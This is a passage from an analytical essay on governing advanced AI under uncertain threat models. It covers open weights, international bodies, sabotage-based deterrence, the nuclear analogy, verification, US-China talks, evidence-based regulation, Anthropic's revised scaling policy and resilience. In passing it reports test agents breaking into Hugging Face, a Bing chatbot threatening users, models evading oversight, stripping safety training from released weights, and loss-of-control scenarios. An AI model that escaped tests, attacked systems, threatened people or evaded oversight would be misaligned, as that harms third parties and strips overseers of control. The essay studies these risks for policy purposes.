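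The main disadvantage of releasing a model's weights is that nobody can undo it. Wallsten points out that once the weights are public, the main limit on their use is the computing power needed to run the model, which costs far less than training it. A poisoner could download the weights and remove the safety training, and no company would see the questions they then asked the model.

Supporters of open release have a strong case when releasing a model adds little risk. If the dangerous information is already public, or defenders gain as much from the model as attackers do, keeping it closed adds little protection and leaves a few companies in charge. Supporters of restriction reply that one new ability, such as real help with making a pathogen, could give attackers the advantage, and that testers may discover it only after release. This reply is most persuasive for the newest models and weaker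 for older ones that many people have tested and whose abilities are available elsewhere.

Open release is also only a partial answer to concentration of power. Suppose a company with a million chips publishes its model. A newspaper with ten chips can study the model for hidden loyalties, but the company can still run 100,000 copies for every one the newspaper runs. If power comes from the number of AI systems running, the company keeps nearly all of it. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar's proposal to share powerful abilities among several bodies addresses this imbalance better. It also adds less to the risk of misuse, because it doesn't require anyone to publish the weights.

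### The threats behind the international proposals

Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, describe four bodies that states could create. Each one addresses a different problem.

| Proposed body | Problem it addresses | Existing models | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission on Frontier AI | Experts disagree about the risks and benefits | The UN's climate panel, the IPCC | Little research to draw on; political interference |
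| Advanced AI Governance Organization | Misuse and accidents that cross borders; states that undercut one another's rules | The IAEA; the UN's civil aviation agency, ICAO | Standards take time, and states must agree to join |
| Frontier AI Collaborative | Countries without access to advanced AI; unstable competition | The vaccine alliance Gavi; the IAEA's fuel bank | Spreading dangerous abilities |
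| AI Safety Project | Too little safety research | The physics laboratory CERN | Access to companies' models; researchers leaving those companies |

The governance organisation could put pressure on countries in the way aviation does. States close their airspace to flights from places that lack ICAO certification, and they could similarly refuse AI products from countries that lack certified rules. This would work best on countries that want to sell AI abroad, and would do little against a government building a system for its own army.

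The dispute over open release would also arise within the collaborative. The collaborative would share advanced AI with many countries, partly so that no state feared falling behind, and could use its systems to repair security flaws or detect misuse. Ho and colleagues concede that a system strong enough for such work would be exceptionally dangerous if someone copied it. A wide membership would reduce the concentration of power but give thieves more places to steal the system from.

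The commission puts off the choice between threats until scientists agree on the facts. Maas and Villalobos (2023), in *International AI Institutions*, found 49 proposals for new AI bodies and sorted them into seven models: scientific consensus, political consensus, policy coordination, enforcement, emergency response, joint research and benefit sharing. Their review includes two objections to copying the IPCC. Almost two decades of international climate assessments came before it, and climate scientists have plentiful data, whereas researchers studying digital technologies often can't get data from companies. They also warn that proposals based on decades-old organisations may underestimate how much has changed, since states now tend to adapt existing bodies or make non-binding agreements.

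Agreement on the science would not settle which policies to adopt. Wallsten reports that the United States and Britain both refused to sign the declaration of the 2025 Paris AI summit. The United States thought it went too far towards regulation, while Britain thought it did too little on governance and security.

Belfield's main concern is a training run that is secret, unsafe or poorly guarded. Governments would first have to regulate the largest runs at home. An International AI Agency, modelled on the IAEA, would then check those national rules, and a Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, would stop advanced chips from going to states without certified rules. A registry and random audits would track the chips. This is a good design against a state or company that wants to join the leaders without accepting the rules. It offers less protection if a certified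 developer loses control of its own system.

MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty is mainly meant to prevent human extinction caused by a misaligned superintelligence, and also to address geopolitical instability and misuse. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the threshold in the American state laws, but let people keep using today's safe applications.

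The draft would also ban some research, including work that makes the agreement harder to verify. Inspectors can find a forbidden training run only if it needs many chips, and a better training method could let a small, hidden group of computers do the same job. But policing research is far more intrusive than counting chips, and would give the coalition power over what scientists may study.

Unlike the other proposals, a halt would leave no superintelligence for anyone to steal or use to seize power. The coalition enforcing it would have considerable power to inspect and forbid, but less than a successful project would give its owner. This argument depends on the coalition including everyone able to build such a system. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for an agreement does not yet exist.

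### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose a way to restrain a race to superintelligence without a treaty. A state that sees a rival nearing superintelligence fears that the rival may lose control of the system, or may keep control and dominate everyone else. They expect states to disable such a project before it succeeds. If every state expects this, none gains by racing ahead. They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

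Sabotage could escalate from cyberattacks or the corruption of a model to the destruction of data centres or chip factories. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists precedents, including Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's nuclear work, American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme, and American cyber sabotage of North Korea's programme, which did not stop North Korea from getting the bomb. In each case, the target had no programme comparable to the attacker's or had little chance of retaliating in kind. These cases therefore provide little evidence about whether two superpowers could restrain each other in this way for years.

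The arrangement would be stable only if each side could see what the other was doing and sabotage it. That conflicts with the remedy for theft, since a data centre strong enough to keep out foreign spies would also keep out foreign saboteurs. *Against racing to AGI* argues that if projects become very resistant to cyberattack and covert sabotage, the threat of missile strikes would be the only deterrent left, which would be dangerously unstable.

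A government also needs to know when to act. A missile launch is visible, but there is no agreed sign that an AI project has become intolerable. A state that waits too long may face a rival with overwhelming power, while one that acts too early may start a war over an ordinary product. Israel and the United States had to make a similar judgement about Iran in 2025, and their strikes caused the IAEA to lose most of its knowledge of Iran's uranium.

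Supporters can answer that states may behave this way whether or not anyone recommends it. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* suggests that threats of sabotage may be the default. If so, governments would still gain from agreeing in advance which projects they would tolerate. Such an agreement would limit each of them, with sabotage as the punishment for breaking it.

### How good is the nuclear analogy?

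The comparison with nuclear weapons is behind most of these proposals. It holds for some features of AI and fails for others.

| Feature | Nuclear technology | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Countable material | Inspectors weigh plutonium and uranium | They could count chips, but anyone can copy weights |
| Visible plants | Reactors are easy to see; small enrichment plants can be hidden | The largest data centres are easy to see, but their purpose is not |
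| Dual use | Power reactors and bombs mostly need different levels of enrichment | The same model can do both harmless and harmful work |

Chips are the closest equivalent to nuclear material because they are scarce physical objects that a registry could track. Their supply is even more concentrated. Belfield notes that each of the dual-use goods controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting states, has between six and 59 manufacturers worldwide. Many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three.

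However, the computing power needed for a given level of performance keeps falling, by about tenfold every two years according to estimates that Ho and colleagues cite. If the IAEA's figure of 8 kg of plutonium for a bomb fell at the same rate, it would be 800 g after two years and 8 g after six. Inspectors would have to look for ever smaller amounts, because material they had once ignored would become dangerous. Belfield says his proposals would be much less compelling if algorithms improved greatly, or if developers learned to spread training across many sites.

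Model weights are a poor analogue for plutonium because a thief can copy them and leave the original in place. Stolen plutonium leaves a gap in the inventory, but inspectors could count every chip correctly and still miss a theft of weights.

Satellites can help inspectors find data centres, but they can't show whether the chips inside are running a model for customers or training a banned one. Switching from running models to training them may take little more than new software, so inspectors could have even less warning than they have with bomb-grade uranium.

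The nuclear analogy is weakest for dual use. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to less than 5 per cent, so inspectors who find uranium at 60 per cent have good reason to investigate. Model weights have no comparable threshold. Wallsten calls AI "omni-use" because a user can move from a harmless task to a harmful one within a conversation. An IAEA for AI could check how much computing power a developer uses, but could not infer from this what the model is for.

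The incentive for joining has also changed since 1970. The Non-Proliferation Treaty offered peaceful nuclear technology, and Belfield's agreement would offer chips. But according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that China had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the most advanced it can buy under licence, because it was developing its own. Bessent thinks Chinese chips are many years behind. If they catch up, the offer will no longer attract China, whose membership matters most after America's.

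The analogy also leaves out the threat of AI agents doing harm without anyone deciding to misuse them. Nuclear safeguards are designed to catch a government that decides to misuse its material, which cannot act by itself. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were running a test that OpenAI had chosen to hold, on computers it was entitled to use, so an inspector counting those chips would have found nothing wrong.

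### Inspections that reveal too much

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2020) argues that arms control is rare because inspections good enough to verify a treaty may also expose military secrets, so a state that would gladly obey a treaty may refuse it. Its main case is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, where information about weapons programmes could also help Iraq's enemies choose targets. A verified pause in AI development would face the same problem.

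Consider two states deciding whether to pause AI development. The pause is worth 10 to each of them. A state that cheats gains a further 30 if nobody notices, and loses 20 if it is caught. Cheating stops paying on average when the chance of detection, *d*, satisfies

30 × (1 − *d*) − 20 × *d* ≤ 0,

which means that *d* must be at least 0.6. The states have three methods of inspection to choose from, with invented figures:

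| Method | Chance of catching a cheat | Harm to each state from exposed secrets | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and electricity records | 0.3 | 1 | Cheating pays, so neither state trusts the pause |
| Inspectors who read code and training logs | 0.8 | 12 | Each state loses 2 by joining |
| Devices that show only whether a chip is in use | 0.65 | 4 | Each state gains 6 |

With only the first two methods available, the states would not agree to a pause, even though both want one. A less thorough inspection method may succeed where a better one is useless because it exposes too much.

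Belfield describes a proposal similar to the third method. An auditor sends coded challenges to randomly chosen chips, and a chip that answers late may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor learns nothing about what the chip is computing. But the chip could instead be busy serving customers, and the test covers only chips the auditor knows about. Ho and colleagues suggest that automated monitoring, possibly by AI, could look more closely at large runs without revealing secrets. Both sides would then have to trust the monitoring software.

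Information exposed during inspections may do more direct damage in AI than in the nuclear case. An inspector who weighs reactor fuel learns little about how to design a warhead, while one who reads the code for a training run may learn how to repeat it. But a computer can answer one narrow question about a file without showing the file to anyone, which is harder to arrange with a warhead.

The same difficulty arises inside a country. A legislature that wants to prevent a coup needs to know what a secured AI project can do and who gives it orders, but wide disclosure could help spies. The information the legislature needs can be partly separated from the information that would help spies. A project could publish its rules of use, its systems' abilities and a list of the offices with access, while keeping weights and training methods secret. A few cleared auditors could then check the published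 account against the systems. The public would still have to rely on the auditors, so the people who run the project should not choose them.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed to discuss

President Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start talks on AI. Bessent said the aim was particularly "to make sure non-state actors don't get a hold of these models", according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. The two countries had agreed on little since 2024, when Xi and President Biden said that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons.

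At their Washington summit in September, Trump and Xi established a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to create a channel for reporting incidents. The White House calls the talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue, using Trump's preferred term for AI (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, 2026). The Chinese account in Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) calls them a dialogue on artificial intelligence. Both accounts put the next round in November.

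Neither account names a particular threat, but Bessent has. According to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*, he said the talks could cover uncontrollable autonomous agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state actors. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he added in a speech on 10 November that the two sides expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, and that the dialogue should prevent misunderstandings between them. The American threat model therefore covers misuse by outsiders, loss of control and accidental conflict.

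The rivals have most in common on these threats, since neither gains if a terrorist or a runaway agent attacks both. The governments would still have to decide what to report. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that one likely trigger was an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. The Hugging Face break-in would probably count under Triolo's trigger but might not under Chan's.

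Triolo added that each government would first need to require its own companies to report serious incidents, and that whether the channel survived would depend on how it protected sensitive information. Coe and Vaynman's problem applies here too, because a useful warning about an escaped agent might have to reveal how it escaped and what it can do. But the reporting government would choose what to send, so it would reveal much less than under an inspection treaty.

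Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent told CNBC afterwards that they had agreed that AI should not take major military actions autonomously, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. VOA reports that no written statement from the talks included the agreement, and neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The Chinese account of the meeting included a promise of more cooperation on AI, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*.

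Nothing the two governments have announced would limit the race itself. Days before the Shenzhen meeting, Washington restricted Chinese companies' remote access to AI chips and tightened its scrutiny of chip exports to several countries. Trump has said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence. Chris McGuire, a former official at the US National Security Council, thinks the September agreement may be close to the most the relationship allows. He says China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up, so it has little reason to accept a limit now.

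## What should be built when the threat model may be wrong?

Governments and companies are choosing how to control advanced AI before anyone knows which of its threats will be the most serious. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described this problem in a 1980 book. Early in a technology's life, people can steer it easily but know too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are apparent, control has become "costly and slow", a phrase Genus and Stirling quote in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. Companies, workers and customers have by then adapted to the technology and will resist changes to it.

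*Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article that reviews some forty years of regulation, finds that industrial democracies managed many risks well despite this dilemma. Some new technologies did harm in familiar ways, as when a new engine emits gases whose effects chemists already know. Accidents in nuclear power and aviation were harder to predict, but a few competent organisations ran the systems, and engineers could add several layers of protection. Regulators did worse when the harm arose in a new way, when it depended on how people responded to the technology, or when the technology was a broad and loosely defined ability. Advanced AI has all three drawbacks, but it shares one advantage with nuclear power, since only a few companies can afford the largest training runs.

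The article adds that regulating late counts as success only if nothing collapses irreversibly in the meantime. It also describes research on fisheries, where nobody knows the exact safe catch. Political pressure leads officials to favor optimistic estimates, so boats overfish even where the law forbids it. Regulators who wait for certainty about AI may face similar pressure from the companies that profit from the technology.

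### Wait for evidence, or make rules that produce it?

In September 2024, five days before Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, Bommasani, Arora and 15 colleagues published *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*. They argued that laws passed without a clear understanding of the risks might do more harm than good, and that "highly committal" policies should require a high standard of evidence of risk. In the meantime, they said, governments should fund research on marginal risk, require more transparency, perhaps through a registry of capable models, and set up ways to detect misuse after release.

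Newsom then commissioned a study from a group of experts. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which early measures may prove useless or unnecessary, while waiting may leave the public exposed. The report suggests addressing this with rules that generate evidence, such as public disclosure, access for outside researchers and reports of harmful incidents.

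A high standard of evidence can nevertheless favour inaction, because the available evidence is not a fair sample of the dangers. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) point out that companies choose what to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published an explanation of the cause. Some harms are also much easier to measure than others. And a record of success can mislead, since the space shuttle Challenger had flown nine successful missions before it exploded.

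Casper and colleagues also describe how industries have used demands for evidence to delay regulation. In 1965, for example, a cancer doctor told the US Congress to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". Casper and colleagues object that five of the 17 people who wrote the 2024 statement had links to AI businesses that it did not disclose. That is a fair complaint, but it doesn't settle whether the statement's argument is right.

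Casper and colleagues mainly propose separating two kinds of rule. Substantive rules limit what developers may do, as a ban on a food ingredient does. Process rules govern how developers do it, as a duty to print nutrition labels does. Casper and colleagues accept that weak evidence can be a reason to postpone substantive rules, but they consider it a reason to adopt process rules at once. They list 15 measures, including registration of models, risk assessments, documented shutdown procedures and protection for whistleblowers. By their count, the United States had enacted only one as of February 2025, a government institute for AI. State laws on frontier AI have since added several others.

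The two sides are closer than their rhetoric suggests, because Bommasani and colleagues also want more disclosure, and the policies they call highly committal are mostly substantive rules. The sides still differ over who must prove what before a government restricts a technology. Requiring strong evidence first makes sense if evidence will arrive gradually and the harm can be reversed, but much less sense if the first convincing evidence would be the catastrophe itself, as it might be with mirror life.

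Casper and colleagues go too far when they call their 15 measures "risk-agnostic". A duty to report incidents needs a definition of an incident, and that definition depends on a threat model. California's definition, for instance, leaves out the theft of an AI model if no one has yet been hurt. Process rules can correct a mistaken threat model only if they also collect information that would seem unimportant under that threat model.

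### Choosing the smallest regret

Suppose a government must choose one of three regimes for the most capable AI models. It can merge all the work into a central project, allow open release, or license several developers who keep their models secure. As the previous section described, merging the work protects against misuse but concentrates power, while open release spreads power but makes misuse easier. The government doesn't know whether misuse or concentrated power is the real danger. The losses below are invented. The regret is how much more the government loses than it would have lost under the best regime for the danger that turns out to be real.

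| Regime | Loss if the danger is misuse | Loss if it is concentration of power | Regret if misuse | Regret if concentration | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central project | 2 | 9 | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| Open release | 9 | 2 | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| Several licensed developers | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Licensing is never the best choice in hindsight, but it has the smallest maximum regret. It also does well for a government that is willing to estimate probabilities. If *p* is the probability that misuse is the real danger, the expected losses are

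central project: 2*p* + 9(1 − *p*) = 9 − 7*p*
open release: 9*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + 7*p*
licensing: 4.

The central project beats licensing only if *p* is above 5/7, or about 71 per cent, and open release beats licensing only if *p* is below 2/7, or about 29 per cent. An official who thinks that misuse is 60 per cent likely to be the real danger should still choose licensing, because the central project's expected loss of 4.8 is higher. Few people could defend an estimate precise enough to justify the central project or open release.

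This result depends heavily on the figure of 4 for licensing. If licensing lost 6 in both cases, its largest regret would be 4, still the smallest of the three. But it would never have the lowest expected loss, because the other two regimes would each have an expected loss of 5.5 at even odds, and one of them would do better still at any other odds. Officials who want to minimise their largest regret would then choose licensing, while those who want to minimise expected loss would not, and the table doesn't show which group is right. A loss of 6 is quite possible, since having several developers gives thieves several targets.

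The table also covers only the threats that someone listed. Suppose loss of control is a third possibility, and competition between developers makes it more likely. The central project would lose 3, while open release and licensing would each lose 11. Licensing's largest regret would then be 8, while the central project's would still be 7, so the recommendation would switch from licensing to the central project. A method that needs no probabilities therefore still has the completeness problem.

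Finally, the table treats each choice as permanent. A government that licenses developers can later merge them or loosen the rules. But nobody can recall published weights, and the directors of a central project might use its power to prevent anyone from breaking it up. Licensing therefore has an advantage that doesn't appear in the figures, provided the licensing authority would change its rules.

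### Making mistakes cheaper to correct

Collingridge recommended decisions that are cheap to reverse and whose mistakes can be found quickly. According to Genus and Stirling, he advised governments to keep several technical options open and, where they could not estimate the cost of correcting a mistake, to prefer options with low fixed costs. He distrusted projects with long lead times, large units, heavy capital costs and specialised infrastructure. A single national AI project built around a five-gigawatt data centre would have all four. Genus and Stirling mainly criticise him for wanting everyone affected by a technology to have influence over it without explaining how to identify those people or stop powerful interests from dominating them.

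Legislators can plan for their own mistakes by including a review clause or an expiry clause. If officials do nothing, a rule with a review clause stays in force, while one with an expiry clause lapses. The right choice depends on whether it would be worse to keep a bad rule or to lose a good one. Emergency surveillance powers should probably expire, because the officials who hold them will rarely ask to give them up. A ban on an experiment that could cause an irreversible disaster should probably stand until someone makes the case against it, because a divided legislature could otherwise end the ban by failing to vote.

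How often a rule needs review depends on how fast it goes out of date. If the computing needed for a given level of performance keeps halving every eight months, a limit on training operations will be about 2.8 times too high after one year and 23 times too high after three. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) proposes a system for reporting dangers inside AI companies. Officials would review the reporting form at least once a year, with a faster procedure for new kinds of risk. The proposal is modeled on bank regulation, whose international standards have gone through several versions.

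Reviews can also weaken a rule for reasons unrelated to the danger. Mehta describes the American rules for designating risky financial institutions as subject to political cycles, noting that officials tightened them in 2023 and proposed undoing part of the change in 2026. By contrast, when NIH relaxed its guidelines on recombinant DNA after Asilomar, experiments had already lowered estimates of the risk.

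Incident reports are especially useful when the threat model may be wrong, because they can reveal a danger that nobody predicted. Companies have reasons not to write them. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice warning firms that an engineer's email about a design flaw may later help an opponent in court. A legal duty to report removes some of the temptation to leave problems unrecorded. Mehta's reporting system would cover stolen models, signs that a model is avoiding oversight and discoveries of dangerous abilities, even if nobody had been hurt.

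Reports achieve little if nobody acts on them. The stuck-valve incident at Davis-Besse did not prevent the same mistake at Three Mile Island. Mehta would send each report to a group of specialists with a response agreed in advance, such as disconnecting a system from the network. Neither of the two federal agencies Mehta suggests for the job has the power to demand reports. Even with a good reporting system, people can learn only from incidents that society survives, so it is a poor defence against a danger that isn't preceded by smaller incidents.

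Another way to keep a rule from going out of date is to regulate companies instead of models. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) observes that developers update their models almost weekly. Many thresholds based on a model's characteristics also missed the first "reasoning" models, which gained much of their ability from a later stage of training. Rules for companies could cover all their models, including those used only internally, along with their security and research practices. Such rules would have applied to the tests that went wrong at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026, whatever the size of the models. They would not cover a small firm that builds something dangerous cheaply, or a criminal who modifies a published model.

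Ball would also let government-authorised private bodies compete to certify developers that meet a high standard of care. This could help if the threat model is wrong, because different certifiers might look for different dangers. But certification would also protect developers from lawsuits over their customers' misuse. That is a substantial drawback, because a court can hold a company responsible for a harm that no regulator or certifier foresaw.

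### Anthropic's promise to pause

If-then commitments let people who disagree about when a danger will arrive agree on what to do if it does. Bommasani and colleagues wanted a blueprint for AI policy that would pair each possible development, such as a model gaining a specific ability, with a response. Anthropic has tested the idea since September 2023, when it published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy.

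*Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, reports that Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability threshold. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, under which the company's system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" in that situation.

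Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the promise. It separates what the company plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company publishes safety goals that it describes as "not hard commitments" and promises a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. It has also made some commitments that apply only if it is confident that its competitors are taking the same precautions.

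Anthropic (2026) said parts of its old approach had worked. The threshold for chemical and biological weapons had led it to develop better filters for dangerous requests, and it had put the required safeguards into effect in May 2025 at a reasonable cost. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar policies within months of the first version of Anthropic's.

The company gave three reasons for the change. First, its thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial that the company supported gave unclear results, and more powerful models were available before the trial ended. Second, governments had moved slowly and had come to care more about competitiveness than safety. Third, one company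 might not be able to achieve some of the safeguards needed at higher levels. A RAND report had described the strongest level of security for model weights as "currently not possible".

Anthropic's policy also argues that a pause by one company could make the world less safe, because developers with weaker protections would then determine the pace of development. Suppose five companies each have a 2 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe each year. The chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.98⁵, or 9.6 per cent. If one company pauses, that chance falls to 7.8 per cent. But if the other four hurry to win its customers and their risk rises to 2.5 per cent each, the chance returns to 9.6 per cent.

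The argument is much weaker if the company that pauses is the most dangerous one. Suppose its risk is 6 per cent because its models are the most capable, and the other four companies have a risk of 1 per cent each. A pause then cuts the total risk from 9.7 to 3.9 per cent. Even if the rivals' risk doubled in response, the total would be only 7.8 per cent. A promise to pause is most valuable when the company making it is in the lead, which is also when that company has the most to lose by keeping it.

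Critics saw the change as a broken promise. In the newsletter post *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz reports that many close observers took this view, and that some concluded that AI companies' safety commitments were worthless. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, a member of Anthropic's board defended the new policy as more flexible than "tying [ourselves] to the mast". Ulysses, though, has his crew tie him to the mast because he knows he will want to be released when he hears the Sirens. Anthropic could release itself from its commitment, and it did so even though its policy says that the situation it fears, in which one careful company stops while careless ones continue, "has not yet arisen".

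This record is mixed evidence on whether if-then commitments work. Anthropic kept its promise when the safeguards were not too burdensome, and applied them even when it was unsure that a model had crossed the threshold. That uncertainty mainly weakened its case for asking governments and rivals to act. The promise to pause failed because the company could rewrite it alone, and clearer thresholds would not have solved that problem. A law that punishes a company for breaking its own framework would also have to limit how the company may weaken it.

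Anthropic now says that outside bodies should decide which developers have to argue that their systems are safe, and whether their arguments are good enough. An outside judge could hold all the leading companies to the same rule, which would answer the objection about pausing alone. The judge would still need a rule for doubtful cases, because some test results will be ambiguous. It could require the safeguards unless the company shows that it doesn't need them, which is Anthropic's practice on biological weapons.

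### Resilience or non-proliferation?

Some defences work against so many threats that they are useful even if the threat model is wrong. Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor base a policy on such defences in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, because people and organisations adapt slowly. They call their policy resilience and contrast it with non-proliferation, which tries to keep powerful AI in a few hands through licences, export controls and limits on open models.

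Narayanan and Kapoor argue that non-proliferation becomes harder to enforce as the cost of building a model falls, so governments would need ever more intrusive controls. Non-proliferation also creates single points of failure. If everyone relies on a few models, one flaw affects them all, and if a dangerous ability leaks, society has had no practice in dealing with it. Many attacks are also easier to stop at a later stage. A shop and a fraudster may ask a model for the same persuasive email, but an email provider can see that the message is going to thousands of strangers from a suspicious address.

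Resilience has a clear advantage when nobody knows who the attacker will be. A company that fixes flaws in its software is safer from criminals, foreign intelligence services and AI agents that have escaped a test. Such fixes would have helped Hugging Face in July 2026, even though few people had expected a swarm of test agents to attack it.

Critics reply that defence can't always keep up. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, who proposed deterrence by sabotage, also recommend non-proliferation, partly to keep dangerous AI abilities from terrorists. A software company can send a fix to millions of computers overnight, but even a quickly developed vaccine takes months to make and distribute, and a new pathogen could spread around the world in that time. Resilience helps least against loss of control. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that some of the measures they favour, such as competition and open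 models, could make a superintelligent system harder to control. Their policy therefore also depends on a threat model, in which such a system is unlikely.

Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, suggested a middle course in 2025. She argued that restrictions can't keep an ability scarce forever, but there is usually a gap between when a leading company first achieves it and when it becomes widely available. Society can use that gap, which she called an adaptation buffer, to prepare.

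The value of a buffer depends on how long the defence takes. Suppose a new model can find flaws in the software that hospitals use, and open models will be able to do the same in six months. If the hospitals need nine months to repair their systems, they will be exposed for three. Restrictions that delay the open models by four months would close that gap. If the danger is instead a pathogen and the country needs five years to improve its ventilation, stockpiles and vaccine factories, the same four months would cut the exposure from 54 months to 50. The country would have to start building those defences well before any model had the dangerous ability, based on a threat model it could not yet confirm.
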